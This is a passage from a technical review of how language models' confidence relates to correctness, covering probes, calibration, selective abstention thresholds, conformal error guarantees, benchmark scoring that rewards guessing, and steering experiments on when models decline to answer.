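Most texts that state Obama's birthplace presumably get it right, but when a misconception is common, many of the texts about it are wrong, and repetition strengthens the false answer. If nine in ten texts that answer a question give the same false answer, a model that predicts text well should give that answer a probability of about 0.9, matching how often people write it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that real training text, unlike the text in the Kalai–Vempala proof, contains errors and half-truths, so error rates may be even higher.

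In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested whether repeating false claims can replace facts that a model has already learned. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 facts. Some of the texts gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of replies with the false answer |
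|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55% |

The share of replies that matched neither the true nor the false answer stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. The models therefore switched from right answers to wrong ones without giving more unclear replies. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, since a badly formatted reply could also count as unclear.

Training may favour the truth when true and false answers are equally common, but this seems to depend on the kind of falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes small models trained on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For each problem, Krestnikov added up the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have produced.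 A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would assign 50% of this total to the correct solution.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave correct solutions 59% of the probability. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave them 49%, and smaller models did not favor the correct solutions either. A false rule of a different design did lose some probability to the correct solutions. A popular misconception resembles a consistent false rule because the same false answer keeps appearing, but results from tiny models trained on mathematics may not apply to facts about the world.

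A model can also gain and lose the ability to reject misconceptions during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested versions of the OLMo 3 models saved at different points in pre-training. Each prompt gave examples of obviously true and false claims, then asked about a common misconception or a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance on these prompts repeatedly rose and fell, while scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. A confidence readout that works for one version of a model may therefore need retesting on the next.

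Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA with lettered answer options, which suggests that models can still learn to doubt a popular falsehood. People often write about misconceptions to correct them, so the training text may contain both the false answer and the evidence against it.

### How much depends on the cut-off

The results depend on where researchers set the cut-off between associated and unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues call an error associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A lower cut-off would put more errors in this group and probably make the group easier to detect.

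The divergence also tends to be larger for confident answers. In the Chicago example, it was about ten times as large when the initial probability was 0.9 as when it was 0.5. So the method probably selects confident errors, and it is less surprising that token probabilities fail to detect them.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, divided errors without examining the model's internal activity. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were:

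| Readout | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on errors chosen because the model's sampled answers agreed. The probes' performance fell less. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the same question set, AUROCs on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 across four models and two question sets.

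These results are more encouraging than the 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors, but the probes may have used the question's difficulty or its subject's fame. In the test on associated errors, page views had an AUROC of 0.48, so fame could not have helped. The AUROC depends on how researchers define the hard errors, but detection became worse under both definitions.

### Larger models and better probes

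Cheang and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards, but this type of error doesn't disappear in larger ones. Tan and colleagues found that as Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The remaining errors were therefore harder to detect on average. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three further samples supported four of a DeepSeek model's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

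Wang and colleagues also tested larger models on SimpleQA. Some, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently when the things named in the question and the answer appeared together in a larger share of Wikipedia articles. This alone isn't a fault, because Ni and colleagues found that answers which often appear alongside the subject are also more likely to be correct. The stronger evidence is that all the detection methods tested on GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters became less accurate as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than chance where it was highest.

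The best probe for associated errors was better than chance (AUROC 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), but its signal is weak in practice. At a cut-off of 0.5, it detected 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. For the most-viewed people, a rule with these rates would discard about two correct answers for every associated error it caught.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much more optimistic results. Linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Tong and colleagues applied a probe of this type to Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA, but only 0.73 on descriptions of similar scientists where the model knew the relevant facts. High scores on general benchmarks may therefore be weak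 evidence that a probe can detect errors in which a strong association competes with a known fact.

### What remains of the third premise

Confidence tracks correctness, and not only familiarity, best when a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge. Even then, the subject's fame explains much of the success, since page views alone detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87. Confidence tracks correctness only weakly when the model recalls a strong but misleading association, and there is no general reason to expect it to do so when a falsehood dominates the training text.

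The weak signal is real, since familiarity cannot explain how well Gekhman and colleagues' probes ranked different answers to the same question. But choosing answers by probe score raised accuracy only slightly. A probe may be good at rejecting answers that the model rarely gives and still have trouble with the wrong answer that the model gives most often.

A model may also contain information about an error that ordinary readouts miss. Tong and colleagues suppressed the phrase in a question that most influenced the model's choice between two answers, then measured how the model's preference changed. This often moved the model towards the right answer when its original answer was wrong, but tended to leave it undecided when the original answer was right. A classifier trained on these changes and the model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions where Llama knew the relevant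 facts, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy.

This method needs a rival answer and many extra calculations. It also works better on long descriptions than on short questions such as "Where was Barack Obama born?", which have few phrases to remove.

A second model can provide information that the first lacks. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Combining a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with a probe on another model's hidden states raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.85. A second model should help most with associations peculiar to one model, and least with misconceptions that both learned from the same kind of text.

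## Choosing when to answer from a confidence score

Every readout gives some wrong answers high confidence and some right answers low confidence. Filtering answers by confidence therefore means accepting some errors or discarding some correct answers. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns on average

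p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is better than abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L)

The cut-off is 0.5 for a penalty of L = 1, 0.8 for L = 4 and 0.9 for L = 9. With no penalty (L = 0), the cut-off is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. In practice nobody knows p, so the rule uses the model's confidence instead.

The rule is much older than language models. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal study of classifiers with a "reject" option to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and how its error rate falls as it rejects more inputs. Chow's rule is usually stated with a penalty of 1 for an error and ε for a rejection, and the system rejects an input when its chance of error exceeds ε. This is the same rule on another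 scale. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L, so dividing by 1 + L gives ε = 1/(1 + L).

### A worked example

Suppose a model with perfectly calibrated confidence answers 1,000 questions, 400 with a confidence of 0.9, 300 with 0.6 and 300 with 0.2.

| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score with L = 1 | Score with L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 only | 360 | 40 | 320 | 200 |
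| Confidence 0.9 and 0.6 | 540 | 160 | 380 | −100 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 200 | −1,000 |

With L = 1, the cut-off of 0.5 keeps the first two groups, which gives the highest score. With L = 4, the cut-off of 0.8 keeps only the first group. Including the middle group raises the score under the smaller penalty and lowers it by 300 points under the larger one, although the model is the same in both cases.

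Suppose the model is overconfident about the middle group and reports 0.85 for it, while its accuracy there is still 60%. With L = 1 nothing changes, because 0.85 and 0.6 are both above the cut-off of 0.5. With L = 4 the model now gives the middle group's answers too, and the score drops from 200 to −100. Miscalibration does harm only when it moves answers across the cut-off. It is also easy to correct here, because a sample of graded answers would show that answers reported at 0.85 are right about 60% of the time.

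If the model instead reports 0.9 for the middle group, the loss is the same but recalibration can't recover it. The 700 answers at 0.9 are 77% correct, so recalibration lowers their confidence to 0.77. That is below the 0.8 threshold, so the model abstains on every question and scores 0. Unlike the first loss, which came from poor calibration, this one comes from poor discrimination, because the model reports the same confidence for the group that is 90% correct and the group that is 60% correct.

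Limited discrimination lowers the score even when calibration is perfect. A readout that separated every right answer from every wrong one would score 600 under either penalty. The calibrated model scores 380 and 200 because 40 of its errors have confidence 0.9 and 60 of its right answers have confidence 0.2.

Using a different confidence cut-off for each group of questions sometimes helps. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single cut-off, no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different cut-off for each class. A question-answering system could similarly use one cut-off for questions about film directors and another for questions about footballers' birthplaces. This works only if the questions can be sorted into groups before anyone grades the answers.

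Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both kinds of loss in Qwen3-14B. They filtered its answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions with cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.85. They also divided the score above by 1 + L, which leaves the score for abstaining at 0. The coverage and score columns show averages of the results at the two cut-offs.

| Confidence | AUROC | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Average score |
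|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Recalibrating P(True) on 500 graded answers did not change how it ranked answers, but using it to decide when to answer went from worse than never answering to slightly better. The selector, a version of the same model fine-tuned on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer is correct, improved on this because it ranked answers better. Using the same 8,000 grades only to rescale P(True) left the score at 0.024. Most of the selector's increase in coverage came at the strict cut-off of 0.85, where it let through 20.9% of answers and recalibrated P(True) let through only two answers.

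### Coverage and selective accuracy

Often nobody can put a number on L. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to a driver, where it is hard to say what each hand-over costs. They instead describe a filter by two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those answers. (They use selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy.)

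Lowering the cut-off step by step gives a curve of selective accuracy against coverage. In the worked example, selective accuracy is 90% at 40% coverage, 77% at 70% and 60% at full coverage. All readouts for the same answers have the same accuracy at full coverage, because no answers are filtered out. They differ in how quickly accuracy rises as coverage shrinks, and an uninformative readout gives a flat line. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same image classifier. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other.

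The curve contains everything needed to apply a penalty later:

average score = coverage × [(1 + L) × selective accuracy − L]

Selective accuracy means little without coverage. At a threshold of 0.85, recalibrated P(True) had a selective accuracy of 100%, but only two answers, covering a thousandth of the questions, met the threshold.

A user might set a penalty, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the same kind of rule is best for all three goals. The model answers when its confidence is above a cut-off, abstains when it is below and, if necessary, chooses at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. If the user in the worked example wants at least 80% of the answers to be right, the best rule is to give all 400 answers with confidence 0.9 and a random 200 of the 300 with confidence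 0.6, so that 480 of 600 are right.

The cut-off in that rule can be as low as 0.6 because the 80% target is an average over all the answers given, so the most confident answers offset those with less than an 80% chance of being right. If every answer must have at least an 80% chance of being right, the cut-off rises to 0.8 and the model answers 400 questions instead of 600.

### Setting the cut-off on held-out questions

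A coverage target is the easiest to meet because it doesn't require grading any answers. To answer 70% of questions, one collects the model's confidences on a sample of questions and sets the threshold at the value that 70% of them exceed. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this step coverage-calibration.

A limit on errors requires graded answers, and the sample can mislead. Someone who tries many cut-offs and keeps the most generous one that meets the limit will tend to pick one where the sample was lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this by calculating, for each cut-off they try, the highest error rate b that is still compatible with the sample. If k of the m answers above the cut-off are wrong, b solves

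Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)^{m−j} = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b, and δ is the risk the user will accept that the true error rate is higher than b. If all 100 answers above a cut-off are right and δ is 0.05, then (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b ≈ 0.03. So even a perfect record on 100 answers only supports a claim of 97% accuracy. The number of cut-offs the search tries is roughly log₂ of the sample size, and it divides δ among them.

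On a standard set of small images, with an error limit of 1% and δ = 0.001, their filter answered 78.6% of the test cases and was wrong on 0.92% of those. They set the cut-off using about 5,000 graded images. With a few hundred graded questions and a less accurate model, the same method would have to abstain much more often.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods give a guarantee of a different kind with a smaller safety margin. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to Google's Gemini Pro. For each question they took the greedy answer, sampled ten more and had the model judge how many agreed with it. That count served as the confidence. On n graded questions, they then chose the lowest cut-off for which

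(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most α.

The proof uses symmetry. A hypothetical rule that could also grade the new question would choose the lowest cut-off at which at most α(n + 1) of all n + 1 questions get a wrong answer. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, they are all equally likely to be among the errors, so the new question's chance of a wrong answer is at most α. The real rule cannot grade the new question, so it adds 1 to the error count as if the answer were wrong. Its cut-off is therefore at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter cut-off never adds errors.

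The argument does not require confidence to be calibrated, or even to lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee would hold even if the readout could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because the model would abstain on nearly every question. The guarantee limits errors, and the quality of the readout determines how many questions the model still answers. For example, if the model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample on 12% of all questions, no cut-off short of full abstention can bring the share of errors below 10%.

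The guarantee covers the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, which is lower than the error rate among the answers given. With α = 0.17 and 1,000 graded questions like those in the worked example, the rule would give the first two groups of answers. Of these, 160 would be wrong, which is 16% of all the questions but 23% of the answers a user sees.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible graded samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off whose error rate exceeds the limit. With a sample of 1,000, a standard bound that holds for 95% of samples raises the safety margin from about 0.001 to about 0.039. Counting agreements performed about as well as using the answer's log-probability on TriviaQA, and it let the model abstain much less on a dataset with longer answers.

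Controlling the error rate among the answers is harder. Lowering the cut-off never reduces the number of errors, but it can raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether the additional answers are right. The symmetry argument above therefore fails. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case with independent questions in which an earlier conformal method exceeds its error-rate limit. The method fails because it picks the lowest cut-off that appears to meet the limit.

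Their own method starts from a strict cut-off already known to be safe and relaxes it so that the model answers a limited number of additional held-out questions. Suppose the error limit is 10% and, with the safe cut-off, the model answers 40% of 1,000 held-out questions with an error rate of 5%. One of their formulas then allows at most 20 more answers, which raises coverage by about two percentage points. In their experiments, which included TriviaQA, the method produced useful gains in some settings but relaxed the cut-off very little where the error rate was already close to the limit.

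### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ systematically from the graded ones. Terven and colleagues tested this by moving their filters, unchanged, from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. On NQ-Open, 43.0% of the selector's released answers were wrong, and its average score was −0.012, worse than never answering. This was mostly a calibration failure, because the selector still ranked answers well. Its AUROC was 0.787, slightly higher than that of P(True) on TriviaQA, where P(True) earned a positive score after recalibration. At the 0.65 cut-off, calibrated confidence would allow at most 35% of the released answers to be wrong, but 45.7% were.

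Strict grading partly explains the selector's negative score on NQ-Open. The grading program counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer after minor clean-up. A person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 the program had marked wrong were right, including 19 on NQ-Open. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score, but only to −0.004.

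A cut-off set with one prompt wording can fail with another, even when the questions stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a cut-off to keep risk at or below 0.10 with one prompt template. At that cut-off, the risk was 0.078 with a more formal template but 0.203 with one that asked for reasoning. Resetting the cut-off on a few hundred graded examples from the reasoning template lowered the risk to 0.067.

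The order of the questions also matters. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged fixed sets of medical and mathematics questions, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. Several risk-control methods then exceeded their limits in all ten runs. With a 5% limit on the mathematics questions, conformal risk control (the framework that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use) ended with a risk of 5.4% under one order and 14.6% under another. The paper's own method, which controls risk throughout a stream of questions, never exceeded its limit.

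Confidence scores are also harder to use when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that question-answering models are more overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question than on familiar ones. Wrong answers to unfamiliar questions can therefore get higher scores than right answers to familiar ones. Moving a single cut-off can't fix this, because miscalibration within each kind of question makes the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across the whole pool. Training a second model to predict errors, using some unfamiliar questions, helped even when those questions came from a different source than the ones in the test.

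The rule for when to answer can also be adjusted continually while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this with only partial feedback, and without assuming that the feedback follows any fixed pattern. The guaranteed bound on how far the error rate can exceed the chosen limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. The method therefore suits a service that handles many questions better than someone with a few dozen.

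### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks set a penalty for wrong answers, usually without stating it. If a test reports only the share of correct answers, an abstention scores the same as an error, so L = 0 and the cut-off is 0. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this scoring perpetuates hallucinations, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores and so favour models that guess. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit is minimal. The paper, published in *Nature*, develops the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

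Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of L = 1 point per wrong answer it scores −56.2 per 100 questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Any penalty above about 0.08 points puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to answer.

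Kalai and colleagues also tested how a model's score changes when the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy | With safeguard | Score with L = 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

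Judged by accuracy, the safeguard makes every model worse. Judged with a penalty of 1, it makes every model better.

Their proposal is to add a penalty to existing benchmarks and state it in each question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might explain that abstaining earns 75% of the credit, which has the same effect as L = 3. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the co-author Santosh Vempala calls the aim "behavioral calibration": a model should decline whenever its confidence is below the target, and the target can change with the context. With the rules stated, the safeguard improved the score of all four models at every penalty tested, including none. (The gain at zero penalty is not evidence about abstention, because there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

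In the table, the penalty favours the safeguard even though the prompts did not mention the penalty. Changing the scoring is therefore enough to change what developers have reason to build. Stating the penalty in the prompt serves a different purpose. It gives the model information it otherwise lacks about whether the tester considers an error slightly or disastrously worse than no answer. Models may not act on the penalty even when it is stated.

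UNU's *Why AI keeps making up facts* supports the proposal and compares it to older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which penalized wrong answers. The SAT's penalty was mild, at a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This gives a cut-off of 0.2, which only cancels the benefit of guessing blindly. Some AI tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalize errors more heavily.

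Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstain also don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912". Terven and colleagues add that a penalty gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a useful safeguard. It does not show how often developers have rejected one for that reason, and companies also have a reason to use one because their customers dislike wrong answers. More accurate models may not make the issue disappear, since some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

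### Deciding when to look an answer up

A system with access to documents has a better option than "I don't know". Suppose that looking an answer up gives the right one with probability r, and that the delay and expense cost k points. Answering from memory is then the better choice when

p > r − k / (1 + L)

If look-ups are right 95% of the time, each one deducts 0.3 points and L = 1, the cut-off is 0.80. Without this deduction, it rises to 0.95. The deduction matters less when the penalty L is higher, so with the same 0.3-point deduction and L = 4, the cut-off is 0.89.

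Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, tested this kind of decision at Meta. They found stated confidence too inflated to use. When Llama 3.1 70B stated a confidence of 80% on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, it was right 33% of the time. They therefore fine-tuned the model to reply "I am unsure" to questions it would get wrong, and used that reply to trigger a search. The reply is a yes-or-no signal with no numerical cut-off for an operator to adjust when the cost of a look-up changes. To save time, the system starts the search and the model together, and stops the search if the model gives an answer.

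On CRAG, the original model answered 58.7% of the questions correctly, so about 41% needed a look-up. The fine-tuned model was unsure on 56.2% of all the questions, answered 39.4% correctly and got 4.4% wrong. Correct answers from memory fell by about 19 percentage points, so roughly 19 of every 56 look-ups were probably unnecessary and about 66% were needed. The paper reports 73.5%, but its formula is correct only if every question that needed a look-up got one.

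Even so, the system was about as accurate as one that searches for every question, and its median response time on CRAG was more than 600 milliseconds shorter. The time saved depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly without searching. On SimpleQA, where the original model answered only 20.0% of the questions correctly, the fine-tuned model was unsure about 93.1% of them, so nearly every question still required a search.

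## Whether models use their own confidence when they decline to answer

If an outside rule withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off, the operator knows why an answer was withheld. The cause is harder to establish when the model itself writes "I don't know". Low confidence may cause the refusal, but so may the topic, the wording of the prompt or a habit from post-training.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence, measured when it has to answer, predicts when it abstains once it is allowed to. They also tested whether changing that confidence inside the network changes how often the model abstains. They ran most of the four-phase experiment on GPT-4o and repeated it on Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

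### Abstaining without a stated threshold

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four options and no way to abstain. For the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, the options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, compared with 38.2% on the original open-ended questions. Its token probabilities were far too high and were corrected with a temperature of 4.1. After the correction, ECE was 0.046 and AUROC was 0.90.

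The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised choosing 5 unless one was clearly correct. In fact, every question had a correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Kumaran and colleagues then related these choices to the confidence c from the first phase with a logistic curve, which can be written as

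P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − c₅₀) / τ))

Here c₅₀ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and a smaller τ means a sharper switch. For GPT-4o, c₅₀ was 0.77 and τ was 0.20, so it abstained on about 70% of questions with a confidence of 0.6 and 34% of those with 0.9. (The coefficients listed for a fit on confidence alone put the halfway point nearer 0.56, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

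Confidence predicted abstention with an effect about ten times as large as that of any alternative tested: how often GPT-4o got a question right over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's general meaning. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. None of the alternatives measured how famous the subject was, so familiarity may have influenced both the confidence and the decision to abstain.

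Abstaining this often raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Compared with the first phase, the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 33.7 percentage points and the share answered wrongly fell by 22.9. GPT-4o's preferred options mostly stayed the same between phases. If all of them had, it would have been right on about three in five of the questions it declined.

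The paper leaves the AUROC of GPT-4o's confidence unclear, so GPT-4o may have used a good signal poorly, or it may have made good use of a confidence signal that was itself poor. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped distributions of confidence, withholding the 56.6% least confident answers would raise accuracy to about 94% if the AUROC is 0.90. But for Gemma the paper gives an AUROC of 0.81 in one place and 0.62 in another. If GPT-4o's AUROC were also 0.62, withholding the same share would raise accuracy only to about 73%.

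Kumaran and colleagues collected stated confidence in a separate step. In all four models, it helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer contained information about both kinds of confidence. Any other information it contained about correctness did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). The decision to abstain therefore seems to follow the model's confidence even when that confidence is misleading.

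The prompt probably increased abstention. After a warning that some questions had no correct option, a model might choose 5 because it judged all four options wrong rather than because it was unsure which was right. The four models also responded to the warning very differently, with abstention ranging from 27% to 82%. Gemma's halfway point was 0.38, half of GPT-4o's. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their finding that confidence predicts abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstain reasonably often.

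### Steering confidence in Gemma

The third phase tested causation by changing Gemma's hidden states. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available, the researchers computed a margin:

m = (highest probability of a real option) − (probability of option 5)

They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for 25 questions with high margins and for 25 with low margins, then steered the model by adding or subtracting the difference between the two averages. The vectors they used were at most 6% as long as the hidden state, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used vectors about twice as long as the hidden state to change refusals about unknown names.

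Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 test questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were right about half the time, so steering changed how many questions Gemma answered much more than how well it chose them.

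Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to ask how the steering worked. This method splits an effect into parts that pass through measured intermediate quantities. If one unit of steering changes a quantity by a, and one unit of that quantity changes the log-odds of abstaining by b, the effect through that quantity is a × b. They compared two such quantities:

| Path | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total effect |
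|---|---|---|
| Shift of probability from option 5 to the real options | −0.55 | 67% |
| Change in how often the model abstains at a given confidence | −0.22 | 26% |

The total effect was −0.82, and neither path accounted for a direct effect of −0.32. The parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds don't combine exactly. The researchers conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and secondarily by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

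The percentages are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because the main intermediate quantity is nearly the same as the decision to abstain. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when option 5 has a higher probability than every real option. The quantity in the first row is the change in the difference between option 5 and the real options, so it would predict abstention well even if the vector only made the model more or less likely to write "5".

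The vector could be doing just that, since Kumaran and colleagues built it from a contrast that includes option 5. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 for the best real option and 0.12 for option 5, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-margin group. They included option 5 because they wanted the vector to come from the setting in which they would apply it. A stricter test would be to build the vector from the first phase, where option 5 doesn't exist, and then check whether it changes abstention. The experiment shows that a small change inside the network can control whether Gemma answers, and that the change is related to confidence, but it doesn't show that confidence in the answer is what causes the effect.

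### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the model to privately estimate the chance that its answer was correct, and to answer only if that chance was above T%. Otherwise, it was to choose 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of ten.

GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it declined. The two had similarly large effects, so the model did respond to the instruction. It followed the instruction only loosely, however. A model that obeyed would switch from answering to abstaining when T passed its confidence. GPT-4o's fitted switching point was

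T₅₀ ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, the switch comes at a threshold of about 46%. It is also very gradual:

| Instructed threshold | Abstention at 80% confidence, from the fitted curve | Abstention if the model obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% |
| 90% | 80% | 100% |

GPT-4o abstained on 47% of all questions at a confidence threshold of 10%. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model with calibrated confidence should never abstain at that threshold. Accuracy on the answered questions rose by only about 1.1 points for each ten-point increase in the threshold.

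The other models weighted their confidence differently. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise in the instructed threshold of 1.80 points in GPT-4o, 1.49 in Qwen, 1.05 in DeepSeek and 0.66 in Gemma. A value of 1 would match the instruction. Gemma also needed a different prompt. With the original wording, it abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that a model can respond to a threshold under favourable wording, but not that it normally does.

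### Scoring rules that open models ignore

With four-option questions, a model chooses among supplied answers, and abstaining is another option on the list. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, instead used open questions, 500 from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA. The main tests covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Under this rule, abstaining earns a share t of the credit for a correct answer, so answering gives a higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above t.

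On half of the questions, Moon varied both t and the format of the reply. Some prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the abstention rates in percent:

| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With the added line, t = 0.5 | With the added line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
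| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
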